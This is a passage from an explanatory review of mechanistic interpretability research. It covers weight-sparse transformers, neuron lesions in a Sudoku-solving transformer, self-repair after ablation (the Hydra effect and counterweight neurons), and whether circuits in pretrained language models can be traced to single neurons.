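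The cosine similarity between each true output vector and the closest learned one averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. The autoencoder did worse even though its central assumption holds exactly here, since every output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list. It could rebuild the outputs fairly well without finding the directions the model uses.

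The same model can be used to study how polysemantic neurons form. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This agrees with the toy models' account of superposition, but with features learned from text instead of invented ones. It also suggests that deleting one dense neuron would slightly disturb many features, but Korznikov and colleagues matched the neurons by their activity and did not test the effect of deleting one.

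### Limiting the connections

Another option is to set most weights to zero, so that few parts of the network interact directly. Limiting the number of active neurons, by contrast, still allows each of them to connect to everything. Leo Gao explains this distinction in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, all choices between two continuations, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those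 in a dense model with the same loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections and uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One neuron is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

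A second task is a harder test because the explanation predicts mistakes. The model has to close a list with either one bracket or two. Its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it does. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake, so at least this finding extends beyond the sparse models.

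Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

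### What sparse weights cost, and what remains unexplained

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI says there is no guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

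Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the small circuits can differ from the full model's actual computation. This can happen because the search for circuits rewards any small set of components that gets the answers right, including one that the full model doesn't rely on. Gao and colleagues checked that removing the circuit ruins performance, which offers some protection, but they agree that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that a stricter one is needed.

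In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much of a weight-sparse transformer people can explain without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

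Rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in an OpenAI model and 9.6% in a sparse model trained by Drori, compared with 1.5% in Drori's matching dense model and 0.4% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable short description. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal does the most damage have a reliable rule.

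### Neurons in a Sudoku solver

The rules of Sudoku determine which digits can go in each cell, so researchers can test a neuron's label against the correct answer on any board. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

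In the last MLP layer, 91 neurons each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two. The correct digit already scores highest for its cell before this layer in 98.77% of cases, so these neurons do not choose the digit. Each neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount, which leads the model to fill in that cell next.

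Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 boards with two cells that could each take only one digit. They mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit for that placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other placement rose by only 0.66. The edit was therefore highly specific in logits but not in probabilities, since probabilities must add up to 1 and most of the lost probability went to the other placement.

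This single-neuron result is unusually clean, partly because the neurons are in the last MLP layer, so no later attention or MLP layer can respond to the edit. The edit therefore works much like one in a network with one hidden layer, even though the transformer has eight. The result doesn't show whether lesions in earlier layers would have such clean effects.

The evidence from those layers concerns attention heads. Some heads in the middle of the network concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the logits of digits that already appear there. Mean-ablating three of these heads raised the logits of illegal moves in their own areas by 0.94 to 1.69 and slightly lowered those in other comparable areas. The effects were still specific, but much smaller. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied one architecture and one kind of puzzle, so it is also unclear whether a network of another size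 would develop the same neurons.

### Weights that help and weights that interfere

Even in a very small language model, a strong connection may not be useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer at Anthropic with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers.

Each input token has a direct connection to the logit of each possible next token. The model calculates each of these about 17 million connections from two lists of 256 numbers, one for the input token and one for the output token. All the lists together contain only about 2 million numbers, so training can't set every connection independently, and strengthening a useful one may create others that serve no purpose.

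The word ACETYLCHOLINE is an example. After the token "IN", the model should predict "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, but signals from other parts of the network usually outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues rewrote the whole model as a set of about 331 million such connections, which they call virtual weights. To do this, they replaced the MLP's neurons with the features of a transcoder, which introduces some error. They measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it changes the output probabilities. For a sample of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much removing a weight increases the model's loss. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

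The size of a weight was a poor guide to whether it was useful or interference. Some of the largest weights were useful, such as those linking a feature for Chinese text to Chinese characters, but others were interference. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, though helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70% of weights increased the loss by only about 0.01, compared with the original model's training loss of about 3.3.

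That still leaves far too many weights for anyone to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, which would be more than 150 million in the full set, although many of the measurements were too noisy to be sure. Removing interference from this description doesn't seem to be enough, and Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser one.

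An experimenter also cannot delete the connection from "IN" to "utions" in the original transformer without affecting others, because this would require changing one of the two lists that determine it, and each list also determines thousands of other connections. In a weight-sparse model, however, each remaining weight is a separate parameter that the experimenter can set to zero.

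## What later layers do when a neuron is removed

Lesioning the cell neurons in the Sudoku solver gave clean results partly because no later attention or MLP layer could respond to the lesion. Most neurons in a deep network have many layers after them, and self-repair in those layers can make an important neuron look unimportant. Duplicate neurons in a single hidden layer can also hide each other's importance, but removing one doesn't change the other's activation.

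### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a lesion is the change in a logit when every other component keeps the value it had in the intact network. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change when later components are allowed to change too. In a network with one hidden layer, the two effects are equal because only the output layer comes afterwards. In a deeper network, they can differ in size and sign.

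Suppose an early neuron has an activation of h = 2 and adds it straight to the correct answer's logit. Here are two networks that each have one later neuron as well:

Opposing neuron: logit = h − 0.7 · ReLU(h)

Backup neuron: logit = h + 1.4 · ReLU(1 − h)

| Early neuron held at | Opposing neuron adds | Logit | Backup neuron adds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (intact) | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
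| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Zeroing the early neuron has a direct effect of −2 in both networks but a total effect of only −0.6, because the later neuron makes up 1.4. In one network, the later neuron is an opposing neuron that was subtracting 1.4 and stopped when its input disappeared. In the other, it is a backup neuron that added nothing until h fell below 1. Because the direct and total effects are the same, the experimenter can only tell the networks apart by also checking the later neuron's output before zeroing the early neuron, or by setting the early neuron to an intermediate value. At h = 1, the opposing neuron subtracts half as much as before and the backup neuron still adds nothing.

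Neither effect is always the right measure of a neuron's importance. A neuron in an early layer may have almost no direct effect and still be essential, because later layers use its output. Neurons are also harder to read in deeper networks, even when none are removed. In experiments from 2026, researchers could read memorized strings from the neurons of one-layer networks, but the strings were far harder to recover from three-layer networks.

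### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. Each of their 1,209 prompts called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. At the last position of the prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by resampling. They calculated each layer's direct effect by applying the model's output weights to what that layer had added to the residual stream.

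McGrath et al. (2023) expected that ablating a layer would lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since the loss might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when its old ones were cut off. In the intact model, some of the later MLP layers lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, which the paper calls erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less.

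In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit of the compensation against the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Although the compensation was predictable there, it fell short of the full loss on average at every layer past the 13th. Attention layers contributed more of the compensation after early ablations, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from reduced erasure in the MLP layers.

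Researchers had already seen something similar in GPT-2 small on the recipient-finding task. When they ablated the heads that copy the recipient's name to the output, other heads, which they called backups, copied it instead. The researchers suspected that this was due to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards having spares. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would also reward having spares.

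### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each head, they calculated

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

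If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. When the same head was ablated, later components might reverse nearly all of the drop in the correct logit on one token and almost none on the next, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

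Some of the repair involved no later head or neuron at all. It came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a factor S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. When nothing except this rescaling follows the head, the change in the correct logit is

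Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling has made up more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's value between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. For one head chosen because it shows the effect well, the scaling factor S fell on 91% of the tokens they examined after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation. They therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest holding S fixed during an ablation.

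They also traced the reduced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they ablated one head and looked for the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most on each token. In more than 40% of cases, that neuron, one of 11,008, made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Usually such a neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Different neurons did this on different text, and in a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. A large minority of the layer's neurons also changed slightly, some in one direction and some in the other, and these changes mostly cancelled out.

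Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. They speculated that the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer corrects the errors that remain in it. If an early head failed to copy a name, the signal that the name needs copying would stay in the residual stream, where a later head could use it. In support, they note that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names on other text even when nothing has been ablated. But later layers don't seem to compensate at all for the loss of some heads that do very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous word.

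They were less worried about the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an experimenter will usually still find them even if a lesion understates their importance. The experimenter may wrongly include or leave out borderline components.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argued that self-repair has one main mechanism, and that earlier studies missed it because they only compared an intact component with a deleted one. Ahmad et al. instead varied the activation of single neurons in steps.

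Their task was to judge statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, and a prompt's partner is the other statement in its pair. Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on one prompt and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The midpoint and the difference are

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

and the experimenter sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) Δ

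The dose λ sets the neuron's activation. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, and at λ = −1 it takes its value from the partner prompt. At λ = 0 it takes the midpoint of these two values, so it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading.

Solving for λ shows where an ordinary ablation lands. Replacing the activation with a value v is a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

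Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and −2 on the false one. (Neurons in these models can have negative activations.) Then the neutral value is m = 1 and Δ = −6, so zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −1/3. This moves the activation past the neutral value and a third of the way from there towards the opposite answer. On the false statement, the sign of Δ is reversed, so zero ablation is a dose of +1/3 and leaves some of the original signal.

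Mean ablation has a similar problem. If half the statements in the dataset are true, its average dose is close to 0, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. For example, if a pair has activations of 3 and 2 and the dataset average is 1, mean ablation gives a dose of −3, well beyond what any swap between the two prompts could produce. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. With resampling, the dose is near +1 if the statement in the prompt that supplies the new value has the same truth value as the original, and near −1 if it doesn't. A study that averages over such ablations therefore combines the effects of many different doses.

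### What the doses revealed

Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with their values on the partner prompt removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers.

They then held the core at various doses and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the margin. (Of these, 54 were single neurons, and the rest were directions in the output of attention heads or MLP layers.) To measure a contribution, they replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core was held at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. They had chosen the components from the weights alone, by whether they raise or lower the logits of words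 such as "true" and "fake". Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight, because it pushes harder against the answer when the core supports the answer more strongly. They call a component with a positive γ a relay, because it passes the core's signal on.

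The strongest counterweight in Qwen is a neuron in layer 27 with an "own" value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The line puts its contribution at −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 at full inversion. The measured values were about −2.87 in the intact model and −0.51 at full inversion. When the core is neutralised, the neuron still works against the correct answer, but by 1.16 less than before. Someone who looked only at the change would see this as compensation.

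Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The test did not measure how straight the line was. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold more widely, because all the components came from a list built around words for true and false. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. With the core fully inverted, one counterweight in Gemma supplied 31% of the margin that remained on true statements, while the corresponding neuron in Llama supplied under 2%.

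Ahmad and colleagues tested the line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicting the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 91% of the variance for Llama, 90% for Qwen, 80% for Gemma and 65% for Mistral (out-of-sample R²).

Beyond full inversion, the line no longer fits the measurements, and the response generally levels off. For the Qwen neuron, the line predicts a contribution of 6.3 at a dose of −7, but the measured contributions were 4.1 on true statements and 4.7 on false ones. At −3 the line is too low, predicting 1.7 when the measured contributions were 2.9 and 3.2. The law therefore holds only within the core's normal range of activations, and some mean ablations fall outside that range.

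The slopes also appear to reflect the trained weights. Components whose incoming weights lined up more closely with the core's output vector tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The same main counterweights responded in versions of the models not yet trained to follow instructions.

These results all come from one task, measured at one position in the prompt. The only other test used GPT-2 small on the recipient-finding task, with the name-copying heads as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled five of them backups. One head had a slope of −0.89, far steeper than the next steepest at −0.13. Other researchers had already identified that head as one that suppresses names the model is about to repeat.

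### Switching on or letting go

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the later components suppress the correct answer in the intact network, and the lesion lifts that suppression, as with the opposing neuron in the first example. "Repair" would then be a misleading word, because the components aren't taking over after the damage. The most direct evidence is that many of them measurably suppressed the correct answer before anyone altered the core.

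The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because a component with a sharp switch could pass this test as easily as a counterweight. For example, a backup might contribute nothing at doses from 1 down to 0, and then its contribution might rise steadily to 1 at a dose of −1. A line fitted to the three main doses would predict 0.08 and 0.58 at the half doses, where the true values are 0 and 0.5, giving an R² of 0.89.

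In a more telling comparison in the paper's appendix, a smooth curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. For the imaginary backup, the curve would have more than twice the line's error. Overall, the measured responses seem to bend gently rather than switch at the midpoint, although a pooled figure could hide a few exceptions.

A linear relationship can also describe a component that looks like a backup. If "own" is 1 and γ is −1, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core is neutral. It seems to become active after the lesion, even though its dependence on the core never changed. Some components in Llama come close to this pattern, and for these the disagreement between the two readings is partly about terminology.

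Other work from 2026 makes a stronger case that some components do switch on. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements of single components in an intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Its method is to ablate the main components first and then search for others whose ablation now matters more than before. This recovered the known backups in GPT-2 small, and the paper also applies the method to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. But a counterweight can produce the same increase. In the first example, ablating the opposing neuron raises the logit by 1.4 while the early neuron is intact and changes nothing once the early neuron is gone. Ablating the backup neuron changes nothing at first and lowers the logit by 1.4 afterwards. The signed effect of ablation therefore falls by 1.4 in both cases.

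*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both responses in one model, Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information are removed one after another, the backup heads contribute more and the suppressing heads suppress less, until almost no suppression is left by the tenth removal. A second experiment leaves the retrieval heads in place and cuts only their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads then hardly respond, or contribute slightly less, so their response to the full removal must depend on something other than the loss of that input, perhaps a signal that travels through other components. The removal experiment doesn't show whether the response has a threshold, because it removes whole heads instead of varying their activity gradually.

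Rushing and Nanda suggested that some self-repair may be only a side effect of pushing a model into a state it never normally reaches. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests a related idea in an image model. Its controls disturb the network at the same place and by the same amount as an ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the ablated block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. A large disturbance alone therefore does not explain the compensation, at least for whole blocks in that model.

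Rescaling of the residual stream also still seems to be part of the explanation for self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights they checked, far below the earlier estimate of around 30%. But their doses swap one signal for another, which need not shrink the stream as deleting a component does, and they say their check doesn't apply to deletions. An ordinary ablation can trigger rescaling and release opposition at the same time, so the older conclusion that self-repair has several causes still seems right for the experiments most researchers run.

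Much of what those experiments recorded as repair was probably released opposition, especially in late MLP neurons, where three separate studies have now found it. The case that it explains all of the recorded repair is much weaker. Ahmad and colleagues say that finding a component that barely depends on the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation would count against their view. They add that their results don't rule out such a component.

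## Neuron edits in pretrained language models

In the true-or-false experiments, one or two neurons accounted for much of a large model's answer. The toy models of superposition gave little reason to expect this, because a network with more features than neurons can spread each feature over many neurons. Many researchers had concluded that single neurons were the wrong units for studying language models and had turned to sparse autoencoders, but work from 2026 has reopened the question.

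### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares neurons with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has". The score m is the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers mean-ablated every unit outside it and calculated

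faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all the units ablated. A circuit that reproduces the full preference scores 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should give a score near 0 if no other units can do the job. About 200 neurons came close to both targets, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice. Circuits of autoencoder features need about as many units. (A neuron counts separately at each position in the sentence.)

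Neurons had done much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had treated an MLP layer's outputs as its neurons. These outputs are coordinates in the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, so they are not neurons in Elhage and colleagues' sense. Using the activations inside the layer instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

A better way of ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap. Ablating every neuron in turn takes too long, so researchers estimate each effect by multiplying the change in a neuron's activation between two inputs by a gradient. The paper calculates this gradient as if the model's nonlinear steps were linear. For example, it treats the activation function x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, as x times a constant, the value of σ(x) on the current input. This takes one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the older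 method. The final ablations used the unmodified model.

Part of the case against neurons therefore came from measuring something else. But finding a small circuit for one task doesn't show that its neurons are used only for that task. In the Boolean networks, a few neurons were enough to compute each clause, and many of them also helped compute other clauses.

The paper also traces how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps. The ranking method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas"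 group made the model name the capitals of other states.

Across 50 questions of this kind, scaling just one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The model has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that single neurons are useless units.

### How many neurons have one job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata at the interpretability research company Goodfire, made the stronger claim that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata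 also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones.

Cammarata calls the positive and negative signs of a neuron's activation its poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata could not yet explain the other 2% to 4%. Neurons that seem to mix topics often detected one pattern first and neighbouring ones later. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

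The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, as Cammarata acknowledges. The toy models can't settle the dispute because their features are usually independent by design, which leaves the network no related features to merge and makes any sharing of neurons look arbitrary. Synthetic data with families of related features, like Brill and Carlson's, would allow a fairer comparison.

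Ablations provide firmer evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then used the descriptions to predict activations token by token. Restoring ablated neurons with these predicted activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. This is a harder test than checking whether a label matches the inputs that activate a neuron, because the rest of the model must be able to use the prediction. They still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

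inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 models to see how the result changes with size. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it had to keep about twenty times as many. A larger model may therefore use a smaller share of its neurons while leaving people with many more to read.

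Researchers can also study a neuron by looking at what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and prompts about the Gospel of John. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, which links two otherwise unrelated topics. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

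An interpretable neuron can still be a bad target for deletion. Silencing the "John" neuron would weaken its contribution to both facts, just as zeroing the shared neuron in the smallest toy model destroyed both of its features. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Most of those neurons represent related concepts, so people can still follow how the model recalls the fact, even though it is spread across them.

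testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want interpretability partly to anticipate problems that have not yet appeared. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations.

### Pushing one neuron at a time

If a neuron's output vector has a readable meaning, adding more of that vector to the residual stream should steer the model. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that output vectors steer behaviour about as well as methods that need training.

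The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and prompted the model each time with "Who are you?" About 4% of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) identified the model as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up one neuron in layer 7 produced a reply that identified the model as a smallpox virus.

These pushes are far larger than the change made by an ordinary ablation. The added vector was between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer, which contains the contributions of all the earlier layers. The replies show what a very strong push in one direction can do, but they are weak evidence about the neuron's normal role. Comparing them with replies under pushes of the same length in random directions would show how much the effect depends on the neuron. The replies are also somewhat unstable, since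 about a third of those under strong pushes changed when the model processed the same prompt in a different batch.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In a demonstration in the Goodfire essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* that requires identifying the main character as Simba and then Scar as the killer of Simba's father. As Yavuz recounts it, removing 18 neurons from a "Lion King" group changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead gave "Scar" a probability of 0.91.

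The random control shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed, whether other neurons would work as well, or whether these 18 have the same effect on other questions. Yavuz investigated this in smaller models by choosing 12 neurons per question and testing all 4,096 subsets. The interventions changed activations only at the last position of the prompt. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen alternative.

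Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and chose 12 neurons by how much zeroing them reduced the margin between the answers. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of single neurons added up almost perfectly, and the ranking of the subsets barely changed when Yavuz rephrased the questions. Zeroing neurons chosen on these questions also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a group that helps the model recall capitals.

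But replacing the same activations with their values from other capital questions, rather than with zero, changed the margin by 1% or less. The activations were nearly the same on every question: their median size was 2.53, and a neuron typically differed from its average on the other questions by 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant value that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information specific to a question.

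A toy neuron with no incoming weights and a positive bias behaves the same way. Resampling and mean ablation can detect the problem, but a random-neuron control can't, because most random neurons don't supply such an important constant.

The other study used chains of two facts, as in the Lion King riddle. Yavuz wrote 20 of them and kept those that each model could answer. This time Yavuz patched the 12 neurons, setting them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In the table, a reversal means that patching made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the final one, such as "Scar".

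| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains reversed by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains where the reply then began with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that worked | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Chains where two subsets with no neuron in common each worked | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Median fall in the margin, same chain | 152% | 189% | 182% |
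| Median fall in the margin, other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |

Patching random neurons never reversed an answer. For the Lion King chain, the smallest subsets that reversed the answer had four, eight and seven of the 12 neurons in the three models.

Part of the effect was general disruption. When Yavuz patched in values from a different chain's two-step question, the margin still fell by 85% to 92% at the median. The matching patch had a larger effect because it also raised the logit of the intermediate answer. The neurons therefore seem to carry information about their chain, but the experiment doesn't show that they represent only "Simba".

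### Why separate subsets can each be enough

The separate subsets look like the OR pairs of the small networks, but they can also result from simple addition. Suppose four neurons each lower the margin by 1 when patched. Which subsets reverse the answer then depends only on the initial margin. If it is 1.5, any two neurons are enough, so two separate pairs each work. If it is 2.5, reversing the answer takes three neurons, and any two sets of three overlap. If it is 3.5, all four neurons are necessary.

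Yavuz's results largely fit this account. The summed effects of single neurons explained a median of 84% to 90% of the variance, although subsets usually had somewhat less effect than the sum. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs tested showed clear interactions. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 reversible chains with a margin below 4, but in only four of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results. Whether a neuron looks necessary can depend on a threshold, as with the duplicate neurons in the XOR network.

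Méloux and colleagues' finding that one network can have many valid explanations therefore has a limited counterpart in pretrained models. Yavuz searched only within 12 chosen neurons and tested whether subsets could change an answer, not whether they could produce the behaviour by themselves. The selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could have missed pairs that have an effect only together. The models were also much smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

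### Which neurons recur across questions and tasks

The weak effects on other chains raise the wider question of how well circuits meet two expectations. A circuit for a task should be consistent, meaning the same units appear across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts that task more than others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

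For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the units by estimated effect and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single neurons. The table gives the results for two ranking methods.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
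| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 89% and 78% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is ablated, compared with other tasks' circuits | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

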